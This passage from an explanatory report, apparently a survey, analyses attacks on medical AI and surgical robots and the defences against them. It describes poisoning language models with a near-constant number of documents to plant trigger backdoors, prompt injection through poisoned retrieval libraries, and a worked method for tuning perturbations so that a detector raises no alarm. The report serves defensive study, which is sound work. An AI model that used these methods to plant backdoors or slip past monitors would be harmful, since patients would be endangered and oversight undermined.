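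### How many bad examples are enough?

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of bad data, which made large training sets look safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that percentage determines an attack's success by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned data carried a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

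The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. It did not work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, when they taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

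This is probably because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Long further training on clean text did slowly weaken a related backdoor. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples.

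That reasoning should also apply to images and robots, but the robot experiments haven't tested it properly. Bühler and Schutera always used 320 clean episodes, so their results can't show whether three poisoned episodes would also be enough among 30,000. For a public collection of 22,900 robot episodes, they scale up by percentage and estimate about 230 poisoned ones. If the number needed were nearly constant whatever the size of the collection, a handful might be enough.

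Counting episodes can also understate the amount of poisoned data, because a policy learns from individual frames. That collection contains 10.6 million frames, or about 460 per episode, so three poisoned episodes may supply well over a thousand examples of the false movement. That is more than the 250 documents that were enough to poison language models.

Poisoning a small share of the data has also failed on robots. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) reproduced two earlier backdoors with 2% of the data poisoned, and neither worked reliably. In tests by Li and colleagues, raising the share from 2% to 10% increased the attack's success on the most diverse tasks from 7.8% to 49.4% for one model. For another model, going beyond 4% made no difference on average. The amount of poisoned data needed seems to depend on what the robot has to learn. Holding one pose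 is much simpler to learn than picking up and placing an object from many starting positions.

The idea of a constant number already appears in the medical literature. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a collection of a million. The resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and nobody finds out for years. The paper calls its scenarios "not documented incidents".

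The scenario also differs from the language experiments because membership of a patient group is not a rare trigger. The clean data include correctly labelled cancers from the same group. Suppose the group accounts for 5% of the million images and 1% of those show early cancer. The model would then train on 250 false examples and 500 true ones, and the attack could do real damage. If the group accounted for half of the images, there would be 5,000 true examples and the attack would probably have little effect. The findings of Souly and colleagues would apply much better to a rare mark hidden in the image.

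### Medical text, scans and shared training

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known medical experiment, described in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They inserted false articles about vaccines into the training data of language models. According to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate. The models then produced 4.8% more harmful content.

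The attack on those models needed no trigger. True articles counteracted the false ones, as correct labels counteract flipped ones, but vaccines are a small subject within 100 billion tokens, so false articles presumably made up much more than 0.001% of the text on vaccines. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, points out that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. General benchmarks contain few questions that would expose a fault confined to one subject.

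*StealthMark* (2026) lists backdoor experiments on chest X-ray models and on models that combine images with text, but notes that researchers have rarely studied backdoors in medical segmentation models. That gap matters for surgery, where a segmentation model might mark the tissue to remove. *StealthMark* plants a harmless backdoor in medical segmentation models as a watermark, so the owner can test a suspected copy with the trigger and prove the copy's origin. An attacker could presumably hide a harmful response to a trigger in the same way.

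Research outside medicine suggests what that could look like. In *ConSeg* (2025), a trigger makes a segmentation model label one class of object as another while its other labels stay accurate. In an operation, the equivalent would be a map that showed an artery as a duct whenever the trigger was in view. The attacker only has to publish altered pictures with false outlines and wait for someone to train on them. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports high success rates for several such attacks, including on recent general-purpose models, and limited protection from six defences.

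Hospitals that can't share patients' scans sometimes train a model together by federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends back only the change in the weights, Δ. With K hospitals of equal weight, a coordinator averages the changes:

θ(next) = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

If one of ten hospitals has poisoned data, averaging cuts its influence to a tenth in each round. Training at the other nine counteracts that influence only where their scans contradict what the model learned from the poisoned data, and they don't when the trigger is rare. An attacker who controls a hospital's computers could also send a false Δ directly, without poisoning any scans.

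The coordinator never sees the scans, so it is difficult to trace a fault to its source. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one compromised hospital makes a shared model misclassify rare cancers. They estimate, with medium confidence, that discovering the attack would take more than a year, based on threat modelling rather than an experiment.

### Cases on the boundary

A backdoor belongs to both kinds of attack, since the attacker plants it during training and the trigger activates it during use. In a perfect backdoor, three statements hold, where y is the correct output and t the attacker's choice:

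f(x; θ') = y

f(x + trigger; θ') = t

f(x + trigger; θ) = y

A poisoned model gives correct outputs unless its input contains the trigger. A clean model should ignore the trigger, but the trigger word on the SO-101 arm only partly met this condition because it also disturbed the clean model. The attack needs both the poisoned model and the trigger, so a hospital that couldn't repair the model could still stop the attack by keeping the trigger out of the input.

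Keeping the trigger out of view is harder when it is an ordinary object. The tests on real robot arms used objects such as a blue cup, which anyone might leave in view. If the trigger were a common instrument or the colour of a surgical drape, the backdoor could activate without the attacker present. The attacker would then need no access during use, but could not control which patients the robot harmed.

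The distinction also blurs in a device that keeps learning while it works. After each new example, such a device adjusts its parameters by a small step η:

θ(next) = θ − η · ∇loss(f(x; θ), y)

An altered image can then spoil the current output, and it also leaves a small change in θ that influences every later output. Suppose a robot learns from a surgeon's corrections, and an attacker alters the video so that the instrument drifts to the left. The surgeon pushes it back to the right, and the robot stores that correction with the altered image. If the correction also changes how the robot responds to normal images, the robot may drift to the right after the attack ends, so blocking the false video would not fully fix the problem.

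A device with fixed weights can have the same problem more slowly if its maker trains the next version on hospital recordings. A forged CT scan that fools its reader today becomes poisoned training data if it is later added to a training set. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which people report scripted symptoms at medical appointments, and transcription software adds them to records used to train future models. They give this scenario low confidence and know of no precedent.

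An attacker can change learned numbers without changing the model's main weights. *BAPLe++* (2026) concerns large medical imaging models that users adapt with a learned prompt, a short list of numbers fed to the model along with each image. A dishonest service could take a hospital's clean, correctly labelled scans and return a prompt containing a backdoor. The main weights would pass any check for tampering. If θ means everything set during training, the prompt is part of θ and the attack is a form of poisoning. Clean data are therefore not enough to protect a hospital when someone else does the training.

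A poisoned reference library is the hardest case to classify. Some medical language models look up documents before they answer:

answer = f(question, documents retrieved from library R; θ)

An attacker who plants a false document in the library R can change the answer without changing θ. By the definition in symbols, this is an attack during use, and it is also a prompt injection if the document contains instructions that the model follows. Like poisoning, it persists, because the document stays in the library and can mislead every user whose question retrieves it. But it is much easier to fix than poisoning, because deleting the document restores the old answers without retraining.

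A false retrieved document doesn't always determine a model's answer. *HealthContradict* examines cases where retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned in training, and either source may be wrong. For medical tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* states that hidden instructions in retrieved material are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

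A surgical robot could have its own reference library, such as a stored atlas of anatomy or the patient's scan from before the operation. Altering the atlas would put every patient whose operation relied on it at risk, while altering the scan would endanger one patient for the whole procedure. In both cases, the camera image would be genuine and the model's weights correct.

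## Who could carry out such an attack, and has it happened?

The people who supply a medical AI system's data are often best placed to attack it. A dermatologist who sends an insurer a photograph of a mole can alter the picture first, without hacking into any system. Misdirecting a surgical robot is much harder, because the attacker needs access to its video or control link and usually has to act while the robot is operating.

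| What the attacker falsifies | Access | Knowledge | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan or photograph for diagnosis | Permission to take or submit images, or a way into the imaging network | The model, or a substitute trained for the same task | Any time before the model reads the image |
| Training recordings | A role in collecting them, or a public collection that accepts contributions | How the developers will use the recordings | Before the training run, perhaps months before an operation |
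| Live surgical video | A point between the camera and the policy | The policy's weights, or recordings of the same task | While the policy controls the instrument, with a new frame about every 40 ms |
| Commands | The link from the console, or the control computer | The format of the messages and how the arm responds | During the operation, though a few milliseconds may be enough |
| Telemetry | The control computer or the signals from the sensors | How the readings normally relate to each other | For as long as the false movement has to stay hidden |

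Outsiders can sometimes reach diagnostic images too. Mirsky and colleagues, who forged the lung scans, also intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network in a covert penetration test. According to Bortsova and colleagues, imaging systems have had more security issues than any other connected medical devices in use. Hospitals also replace software slowly, so a known weakness could remain in place for years. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most hospitals still recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978.

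### Open data and shared networks

Information about surgical policies is becoming easier to get. Jin and colleagues warn that published datasets, policy weights and technical details may help attackers. They cite Open-H-Embodiment (2026), a large dataset for training general-purpose models for medical robots. They gave the attacker in their study the policy's weights partly because researchers increasingly release such policies openly.

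An attacker could train a substitute policy on a public dataset and prepare the attack on it, since the disruptive lighting attack carried over from one policy to another trained on the same recordings. A hospital would probably fine-tune a public policy on its own operations, so the attacker would know the starting weights but not the final ones. Fine-tuning may not protect the robot much, because Zhou and colleagues found that it barely changes the parts of a robot model that process images. Jin and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, so it is uncertain how well it would work on a surgical robot.

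A public collection that accepts outside recordings also lets an attacker submit poisoned data, and a few bad demonstrations may be enough to corrupt a policy trained on it. The difficulty depends on whether the curators check submissions. Open release can also improve safety, since independent researchers can find weaknesses before any hospital uses the policy.

Telesurgery lets attackers reach the robot from more places. In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Surgeons have since performed other procedures remotely, including prostate removal and treatment of the heart's arteries. Jin and colleagues report that telesurgery has recently been moving to commercial 5G and fibre networks because leased lines are too expensive for wide use and unavailable in rural areas. On commercial networks, the video and the surgeon's commands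 travel through equipment that the hospital does not own.

Access to a surgical robot's network is enough to let an attacker change the data only if the robot accepts commands from any source, as the RAVEN II did. If the connection is properly encrypted and authenticated, an attacker on the network could still disrupt an operation by delaying or blocking messages, but would first have to compromise a computer at one end to insert a believable false picture.

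Timing the attack also remains difficult. A robot that takes over only a repetitive subtask, such as suturing, might control the instrument for a few minutes in a long operation. The attacker has to recognise when the robot is in control, and for a steering attack also needs a view of the anatomy.

### The incident record

Jin and colleagues describe their 2026 study as "theoretical". Learned surgical policies had not reached clinical use when they wrote it, so nobody could have attacked one during routine surgery. The record is less conclusive on whether anyone has attacked the AI systems that hospitals already use.

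In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where two of them worked, added that adversarial examples were yet to have a significant impact outside research in any field. Both statements are more than seven years old, and many more medical devices now use AI.

More recent research also offers indirect evidence that no such attack has been publicly confirmed. Abtahi and colleagues used hypothetical poisoning scenarios in 2026, and would presumably have cited a confirmed attack if they had known of a good example. This is only weak evidence about attacks that nobody has recognised or made public.

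Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2019 market report predicting that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. This prediction is not evidence that such attacks occurred, and it covered only attacks on AI systems, which may have been a small part of all cybercrime.

An attack can also leave little evidence. A doctor who checks an altered X-ray sees an ordinary X-ray with a wrong computer reading, which is also what an honest error looks like. If the attacker alters live video, investigators may need recordings from both ends of the link to find the difference. The number of confirmed cases therefore depends on more than the number of attacks:

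expected confirmed cases = attacks × chance of an investigation for tampering × chance that it identifies the attack

As a made-up example, suppose there were 100 attacks, hospitals investigated one in 20 for tampering, and one in ten of those investigations identified the cause. The expected number of confirmed cases would be 0.5, and there would be a 61% chance of none. A lack of confirmed cases therefore can't establish that attacks are rare unless someone has been looking for them.

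Regulators may have become less able to look for problems in medical AI. Current and former scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units were laid off or left in early 2025. Their work had included trying to "break" the models in medical devices. A government spokesperson said the FDA still applied the same rigorous standards to these devices and was continuing to recruit.

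### Ransomware and device errors

Ordinary cybercrime has already disrupted hospitals on a large scale, and the attackers needed no knowledge of medical AI models. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the victim pays. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through the British health service, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, interrupted payments to hospitals and doctors across the United States.

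Devices can also give surgeons false information when nobody has attacked them. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, covers the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations. TruDi displays the position of the instruments inside the patient's head, but the surgeon moves them by hand, so it is not a robot.

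In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. The company says the software identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. In the roughly three years before this change, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. By November 2025, these reports described injuries to at least ten people, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was.

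If the later reports cover about four years, the number rose from roughly three a year to 25. Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period, so the rate per operation could have risen less. The FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident and that the reports alone cannot establish who or what was at fault.

Two patients who suffered strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, have each sued in Texas. One alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to bring the AI to market quickly and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order restricts access to the supporting documents.

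Acclarent denies the claims and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI to any alleged injury. Integra also said the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The litigation has not settled the cause. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition about disclosing redacted parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Arabic-language article on medical AI in the courts. The ruling concerned only access to evidence. In February, Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported a similar dispute before a federal judge in Fort Worth, where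 one of the two patients filed her case.

The alleged errors also don't clearly match what the AI does. The system locates an instrument by tracking it and aligning the scan with the patient, whereas Acclarent describes the AI as dealing with anatomy and routes. Faulty tracking, poor set-up or a surgeon's mistake could all lead to the same injury. Reuters mentions no allegation of tampering in either suit. But if someone had falsified the displayed position, the first report to the FDA would probably also have described a surgeon who was given the wrong location.

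Reports about other devices are just as hard to interpret. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices with AI. Only 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. After a review, Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event and that some of the others came from data display problems. It did not fully explain each case. If it takes a manufacturer's review to tell a faulty model from a faulty display, a deliberate attack could easily be mistaken for either.

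### Fraud, workarounds and simpler methods

Researchers who expect attacks on medical AI mostly expect them to come from people inside the health system, for money. Many such people in the United States could profit, because insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to the diagnoses and procedures they record. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. In one common practice, upcoding, a provider bills for a more expensive service than it performed. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of forging medical images with generative models, also gives fraud as a motive.

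Finlayson and colleagues describe how ordinary fraud might lead to adversarial examples. An insurer could require a melanoma classifier to confirm that a mole needs removing. A dishonest dermatologist would first submit a picture of another patient's cancer. The insurer could respond by checking that each picture belongs to the right patient, since skin features can identify a person much as fingerprints do. The dermatologist would then have a reason to add an invisible perturbation to the patient's own picture, so that it passes the identity check and the classifier still confirms the removal.

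This fraud could lead a surgeon to cut healthy tissue even if no robot is involved. A similar crime has already happened without AI. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary surgical procedures.

Other insiders have different incentives. In one hypothetical case, an insurer alters photographs of mildly diseased retinas so that a model finds no disease and the insurer pays for fewer eye operations. In another, a drug company alters the scans taken after treatment so that a model measures smaller tumours. Finlayson and colleagues cite median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval, so even a small change in a trial's result could be worth a lot of money.

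There is strong evidence for these incentives but much weaker evidence that they will lead to adversarial attacks. None of the fraud in these estimates involved computed perturbations. The melanoma scenario also depends on insurers letting an image classifier decide claims and on simpler fraud no longer working.

Tom Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that some of these supposed attacks would be reasonable attempts to correct a machine. If y is the right answer, x the original input and x' the altered one, he contrasts two cases:

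attack: f(x) = y and f(x') ≠ y

workaround: f(x) ≠ y and f(x') = y

The change makes a correct model wrong in the first case and a wrong model correct in the second. Doctors may disagree about whether a borderline mole is cancerous, and if nobody knows the correct diagnosis, nobody can tell which has happened. Slee also notes that a broad enough definition of an attack would include writing an appealing CV to get past a hiring program.

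He supports the argument with evidence from other automated systems. Legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied welfare caseworkers in Ontario who had to enter clients' details into a program that decided what each client would receive. They learned to enter the details in ways that brought the decisions closer to their own reading of the client's needs and the law.

Systems like these inevitably make errors. A model that is right about 95% of 10,000 claims is wrong about 500, and some of those errors may deny patients care they need. Rules that prevent every alteration would stop fraud but also keep doctors from quietly correcting those 500 decisions.

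Finlayson and colleagues had recognised part of this problem. They mention a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and adds special phrases to the record so that an insurer's model will approve it. They also cite advice from the Endocrine Society against billing for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to refuse the claim. The society recommended listing the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, which would keep every code on the bill accurate.

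Slee's sharper criticism is that the 2019 article treats doctors as the likely attackers and neglects insurers. That is fair, although the 2018 paper had included an insurer who alters retinal photographs. A current lawsuit shows why the omission matters. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that plaintiffs in Minnesota accuse UnitedHealth Group of using an algorithm, nH Predict, in decisions to stop paying for care that patients still needed. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the company to hand over some documents but did not decide whether the accusation was true. The case concerns how an insurer used its own model, so the alleged harm did not require anyone to fool the model.

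Slee's argument works best for billing codes and written records, where doctors already choose among several truthful descriptions. It is less convincing for computed pixel changes, because a doctor who believes a classifier is wrong can say so openly in an appeal, while a hidden change to the image prevents anyone else from reviewing the disagreement. Rotating a picture falls in between, because some angles can change a classifier's answer, but a dermatologist is free to hold the camera at any angle.

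Some security researchers doubt that attackers will bother with adversarial examples. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that people who attack working systems tend to use simple, low-effort tricks. Upcoding and ransomware fit this view, since both bring in money without perturbations. Software could make perturbations easy to produce, though, and Finlayson and colleagues already assume in their sequence that fraudsters would use easier methods for as long as those worked.

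The argument that attackers would choose simpler methods is even stronger for surgical robots. A criminal who wants a ransom only has to stop operations, and the RAVEN II experiments showed that an attacker could do this by repeatedly triggering the emergency stop. Steering an instrument into healthy tissue would mainly suit someone who wanted to injure a particular patient and make it look like a malfunction. That person would need access to the robot during the patient's operation and would probably find it easier to attack the patient elsewhere.

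## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defences against false data lie outside the neural network. A hospital can authenticate a robot's video and commands, and a separate program can limit where the instrument goes. Attempts to make the network itself harder to fool have worked much less well on surgical robots. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one such defence reduced the robot's successes by two-thirds even without an attack.

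### Training a network on attacks

Adversarial training gives a network altered images while it is still learning. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for the weights with the lowest loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)], with the size of δ ≤ ε

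The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on the current network, and the minimum outside them is the training. The training program runs PGD on a batch of images, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. The network therefore can't reduce its error by memorising one set of perturbations.

This takes a lot of computation. If the attack has seven steps, each adjustment of the weights needs eight backward passes instead of one. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network had to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images. In 2017, their best networks classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried, but only 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, lists a later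 network that classified about 70% of CIFAR-10 correctly under PGD.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues' work on non-robust features suggests that this happens because some of the patterns an attacker can reverse are useful, and a network that learns to ignore them loses information. Biomedical images contain such patterns too, so a medical model trained this way may be less accurate for every patient.

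A variant called TRADES lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. (They are a third team led by a Zhang, separate from those who studied the RAVEN II and surgical video.)

error under attack = error on clean images + boundary error

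The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a boundary between labels for an attack to succeed. TRADES reduces both parts by minimising

loss on the clean image + β × largest change in the output within the budget

where a larger β favours stability over accuracy.

In a simple example of how far the two aims can conflict, a line is divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate between stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can always reach a neighbouring stripe and reverse its answer. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere, like a robot policy that ignores its camera, is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse. Training leads to the first classifier when β is near zero and to the second when β is very large.

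### Two defences on a surgical robot

Jin and colleagues tried JPEG compression and TRADES on the ACT policy in the debridement task. JPEG compression, which needs no retraining, splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily, which may erase a faint perturbation. For TRADES, the researchers used the change in the robot's movement instead of the change in the label, and trained the policy against disruptive versions of all three attacks in turn.

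The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Images given to the policy | No defence | JPEG | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 | Not reported | 3 |
| Fixed pattern | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Per-frame attack | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Lighting attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JPEG compression had no effect on the lighting attack, probably because it preserves broad changes in brightness. Its apparent benefits against the other two attacks are uncertain. If compression made no difference to the per-frame attack, all three successes would still fall in the compressed group by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also don't describe an attack that accounted for the compression, and an attacker who knew about it could look for a perturbation that survives JPEG's rounding.

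The damage from TRADES is the clearest result. Successes fell from nine to three, a drop that would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred, and most of the failures came from imprecise grasping. That fits the stripes example, since a policy trained to react less to small changes in the image may also react less to the exact position of the foam. The researchers had already chosen the mildest of three settings, with β at 1, while the original TRADES work used 6.

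A hospital would also have to weigh the cost on ordinary days against the benefit during an attack. Suppose a share q of all runs faces the per-frame attack and the rest face none. Using the rates in the table, the two policies succeed equally often when

0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q

which gives q = 0.75. TRADES would therefore increase the number of successes only if attackers interfered with more than three runs in four. Counting successes ignores how harmful each failure is, and a policy that misses its grasp may be safer than one that lurches. But this policy also failed every time under the lighting attack, so a hospital would be paying for protection with a large gap in it.

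### A guarantee with a radius

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a proof that even a stronger attack will fail, provided its changes to the image stay within a certain size. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this majority vote can withstand. Let pA be the probability of the most common label among noisy copies, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than R can change the answer, where

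R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Length here means the straight-line distance between the two images, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58

The proof works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If 99% of the cloud lies on one side of a boundary, a small perturbation can't move half of it across. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and the perturbation points straight towards it. R is the size of the perturbation that would bring the vote to a tie in that case.

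The perturbation in the earlier tumour example changed all 150,528 values by 4/255. Its length is

(4/255) × √150,528 = 6.1

or more than ten times R. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 0.58 allows a change of only 0.0015 per value, less than half of one brightness step out of 255. The guarantee covers that, or a much larger change to a few pixels, but not the standard invisible attack. An attack longer than R may still fail. Cohen and colleagues showed only that the two probabilities can't rule it out.

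More noise increases R, but it also hides the picture. Covering a length of 6.1 at the same level of agreement would require a σ of about 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet's everyday photographs.

| Certified radius | Noise, σ | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
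| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The vote also takes time. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99 requires at least 688 noisy copies, and 688 are enough only if the network gives them all the same label. At 25 frames a second, the network would have to run at least 17,200 times a second.

For a robot, the guarantee is weaker still, because a movement has no majority label. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that covers the average of any output that stays between two limits. Suppose a joint can turn up to 1° either way in each step, and its average over the noisy copies of a clean image is 0°. With σ at 0.25 and a perturbation of length 0.58, the result guarantees only that the average stays within 0.98° of zero, which is almost the full 1°. It guarantees an error of at most 0.1° only for perturbations up to about 0.03 in length.

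Lighting changes also fall far outside the guarantee. Brightening every pixel value by a twentieth of the full range produces a change of length 19. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on noise that protects regions of other shapes, which might suit lighting changes better. It also describes several negative results about the method.

### Why detectors fail against people who know them

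The detector that Ma and colleagues trained to recognise altered scans faced only attacks designed to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can fool both at once by searching for the perturbation that minimises

loss(f(x + δ), t) + c × suspicion score of (x + δ)

where t is the label the attacker wants and c sets how much weight to give to staying hidden.

The extra demand may cost the attacker very little. Return to the tumour detector, and suppose that a second program adds up the same 150,528 values with its own weights, all of similar size, and raises an alarm if the total rises. Its weights have the same sign as the tumour detector's for 60% of the values and the opposite sign for 40%. The original attack raises the alarm score, because more changes push it up than down. The attacker can fix this by leaving a third of the matching values unchanged. The remaining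 changes cancel out in the alarm program but still have 80% of their effect on the tumour score. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 5/255 makes up the difference:

0.8 × (5/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 = 2.36

The probability of a tumour is 59%, as before, and the alarm score has not moved.

Real detectors are more complex than this, but an image has so many values that an attacker can usually satisfy a few extra conditions. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger attackers had broken many defences proposed without proofs. A detector's score against old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against new ones, and a fair test needs an attacker who knows how the detector works.

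Detectors can still make attacks harder. Jin and colleagues measured how similar each video frame was to the one before it, with 1 meaning identical. The per-frame attack scored between 0.90 and 0.99, so a check for flicker might often catch it. The lighting attack scored about 0.99 every time, as did harmless random noise.

To defend against false captions in surgical video, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking frames for unexpected text before the VLM receives them. Operating-room video often contains genuine text, such as gas pressures, so the filter would have to distinguish genuine readouts from false ones. A simpler defence would be to give the model the camera's picture before any equipment adds text, and to treat any text in it as suspect.

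Zhang and colleagues also propose comparing a model's intermediate answers with its verdict. Under attack, Qwen 2.5-VL described the colour correctly in 87% of its answers about bleeding but reached the right verdict in only 67%, so at least 20% of its answers combined a correct colour with a wrong verdict, a contradiction that a program could flag. This check would miss cases in which the caption had corrupted every step. Earlier defences for medical VLMs, including cautionary instructions and supervision by a second AI system, were largely ineffective.

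### Proving where the data came from

Authentication avoids the question of whether an image looks suspicious. The camera and the robot's computer share a secret key. For each frame, the camera calculates a short code, called a tag, from the key, the frame's number and every value in the image:

tag = MAC(key, frame number, image)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag calculated from a video frame, its frame number and a secret key. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if its result differs. Changing one pixel by one brightness step changes the tag, so the check detects even small, well-designed perturbations. The frame number prevents an attacker from replaying old video. The same method works for a surgeon's commands and for telemetry, and a scanner can sign a CT scan so that later changes can be detected.

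A 32-byte tag adds only 0.02% to an image of the size that Jin and colleagues used, which takes up about 150,000 bytes. The harder work is giving every device a key, replacing keys that leak, and connecting equipment from different manufacturers. Any device that compresses the video or adds text to it on the way will also invalidate the tag, so it needs its own key and becomes another place to attack.

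A valid authentication tag proves only that the data came from someone with the key and have not changed since. Checking tags would have stopped outsiders from sending commands to the RAVEN II surgical robot, and checking a signature from the scanner would reveal that CT scans had been altered, as they were when Mirsky and colleagues added tumours to them. These checks don't help if an attacker puts a sticker on the lens, takes over the computer that holds the key or poisons the model.

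The robot also needs a rule for what to do with a rejected frame. If it stops at once, an attacker who can't forge video can still halt the operation by damaging the video. If it carries on using the last good frame, it can't see what has changed since. Holding still and handing control to a surgeon is probably the best choice in most cases, if a surgeon is in the room or has another way to reach the robot.

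### Checking one sensor against another

False data are harder to hide if the attacker has to alter several sensors consistently. A robot can use its joint readings to calculate where the instrument should appear in the camera image, then compare that with where it does appear. This check would expose a forged video that showed the instrument in the wrong place, but not an invisible perturbation, which changes the policy's output without moving the instrument in the image.

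A second policy using a different camera and a separate cable could help catch that, with the robot stopping whenever the two policies output clearly different movements. The second policy should also be trained on different recordings, because the disruptive lighting attack carried over between two policies trained on the same ones. This means paying for a second set of demonstrations. Even without an attack, the two policies may often disagree, since there are many acceptable ways to pick up a piece of tissue, and every disagreement would interrupt the operation.

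### Limits on movement

A simple program between the policy and the motors can block dangerous movements, whatever their cause. Speed limits give people more time to react but are not enough alone. Observers in Jin and colleagues' informal experiment took about five seconds to notice the lighting attack. Keeping an instrument within 1 mm of its path for that long would require a limit of 0.2 mm per second, which is far too slow for most work. Force limits reduce tearing and bruising, but an electric cutting tool or a sharp blade can do serious damage with very little force.

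A forbidden region protects a particular structure. The program stores a map of the structure, adds a safety margin and stops the instrument at the edge:

permitted depth = the smaller of (ordered depth) and (mapped depth of the artery − margin)

Suppose an artery lies 8 mm below the instrument's starting point, the margin is 3 mm, and an attack makes the policy command a depth of 20 mm. The table shows how deep the instrument actually goes.

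| Condition | Real depth of artery | Depth on the map | Instrument stops at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
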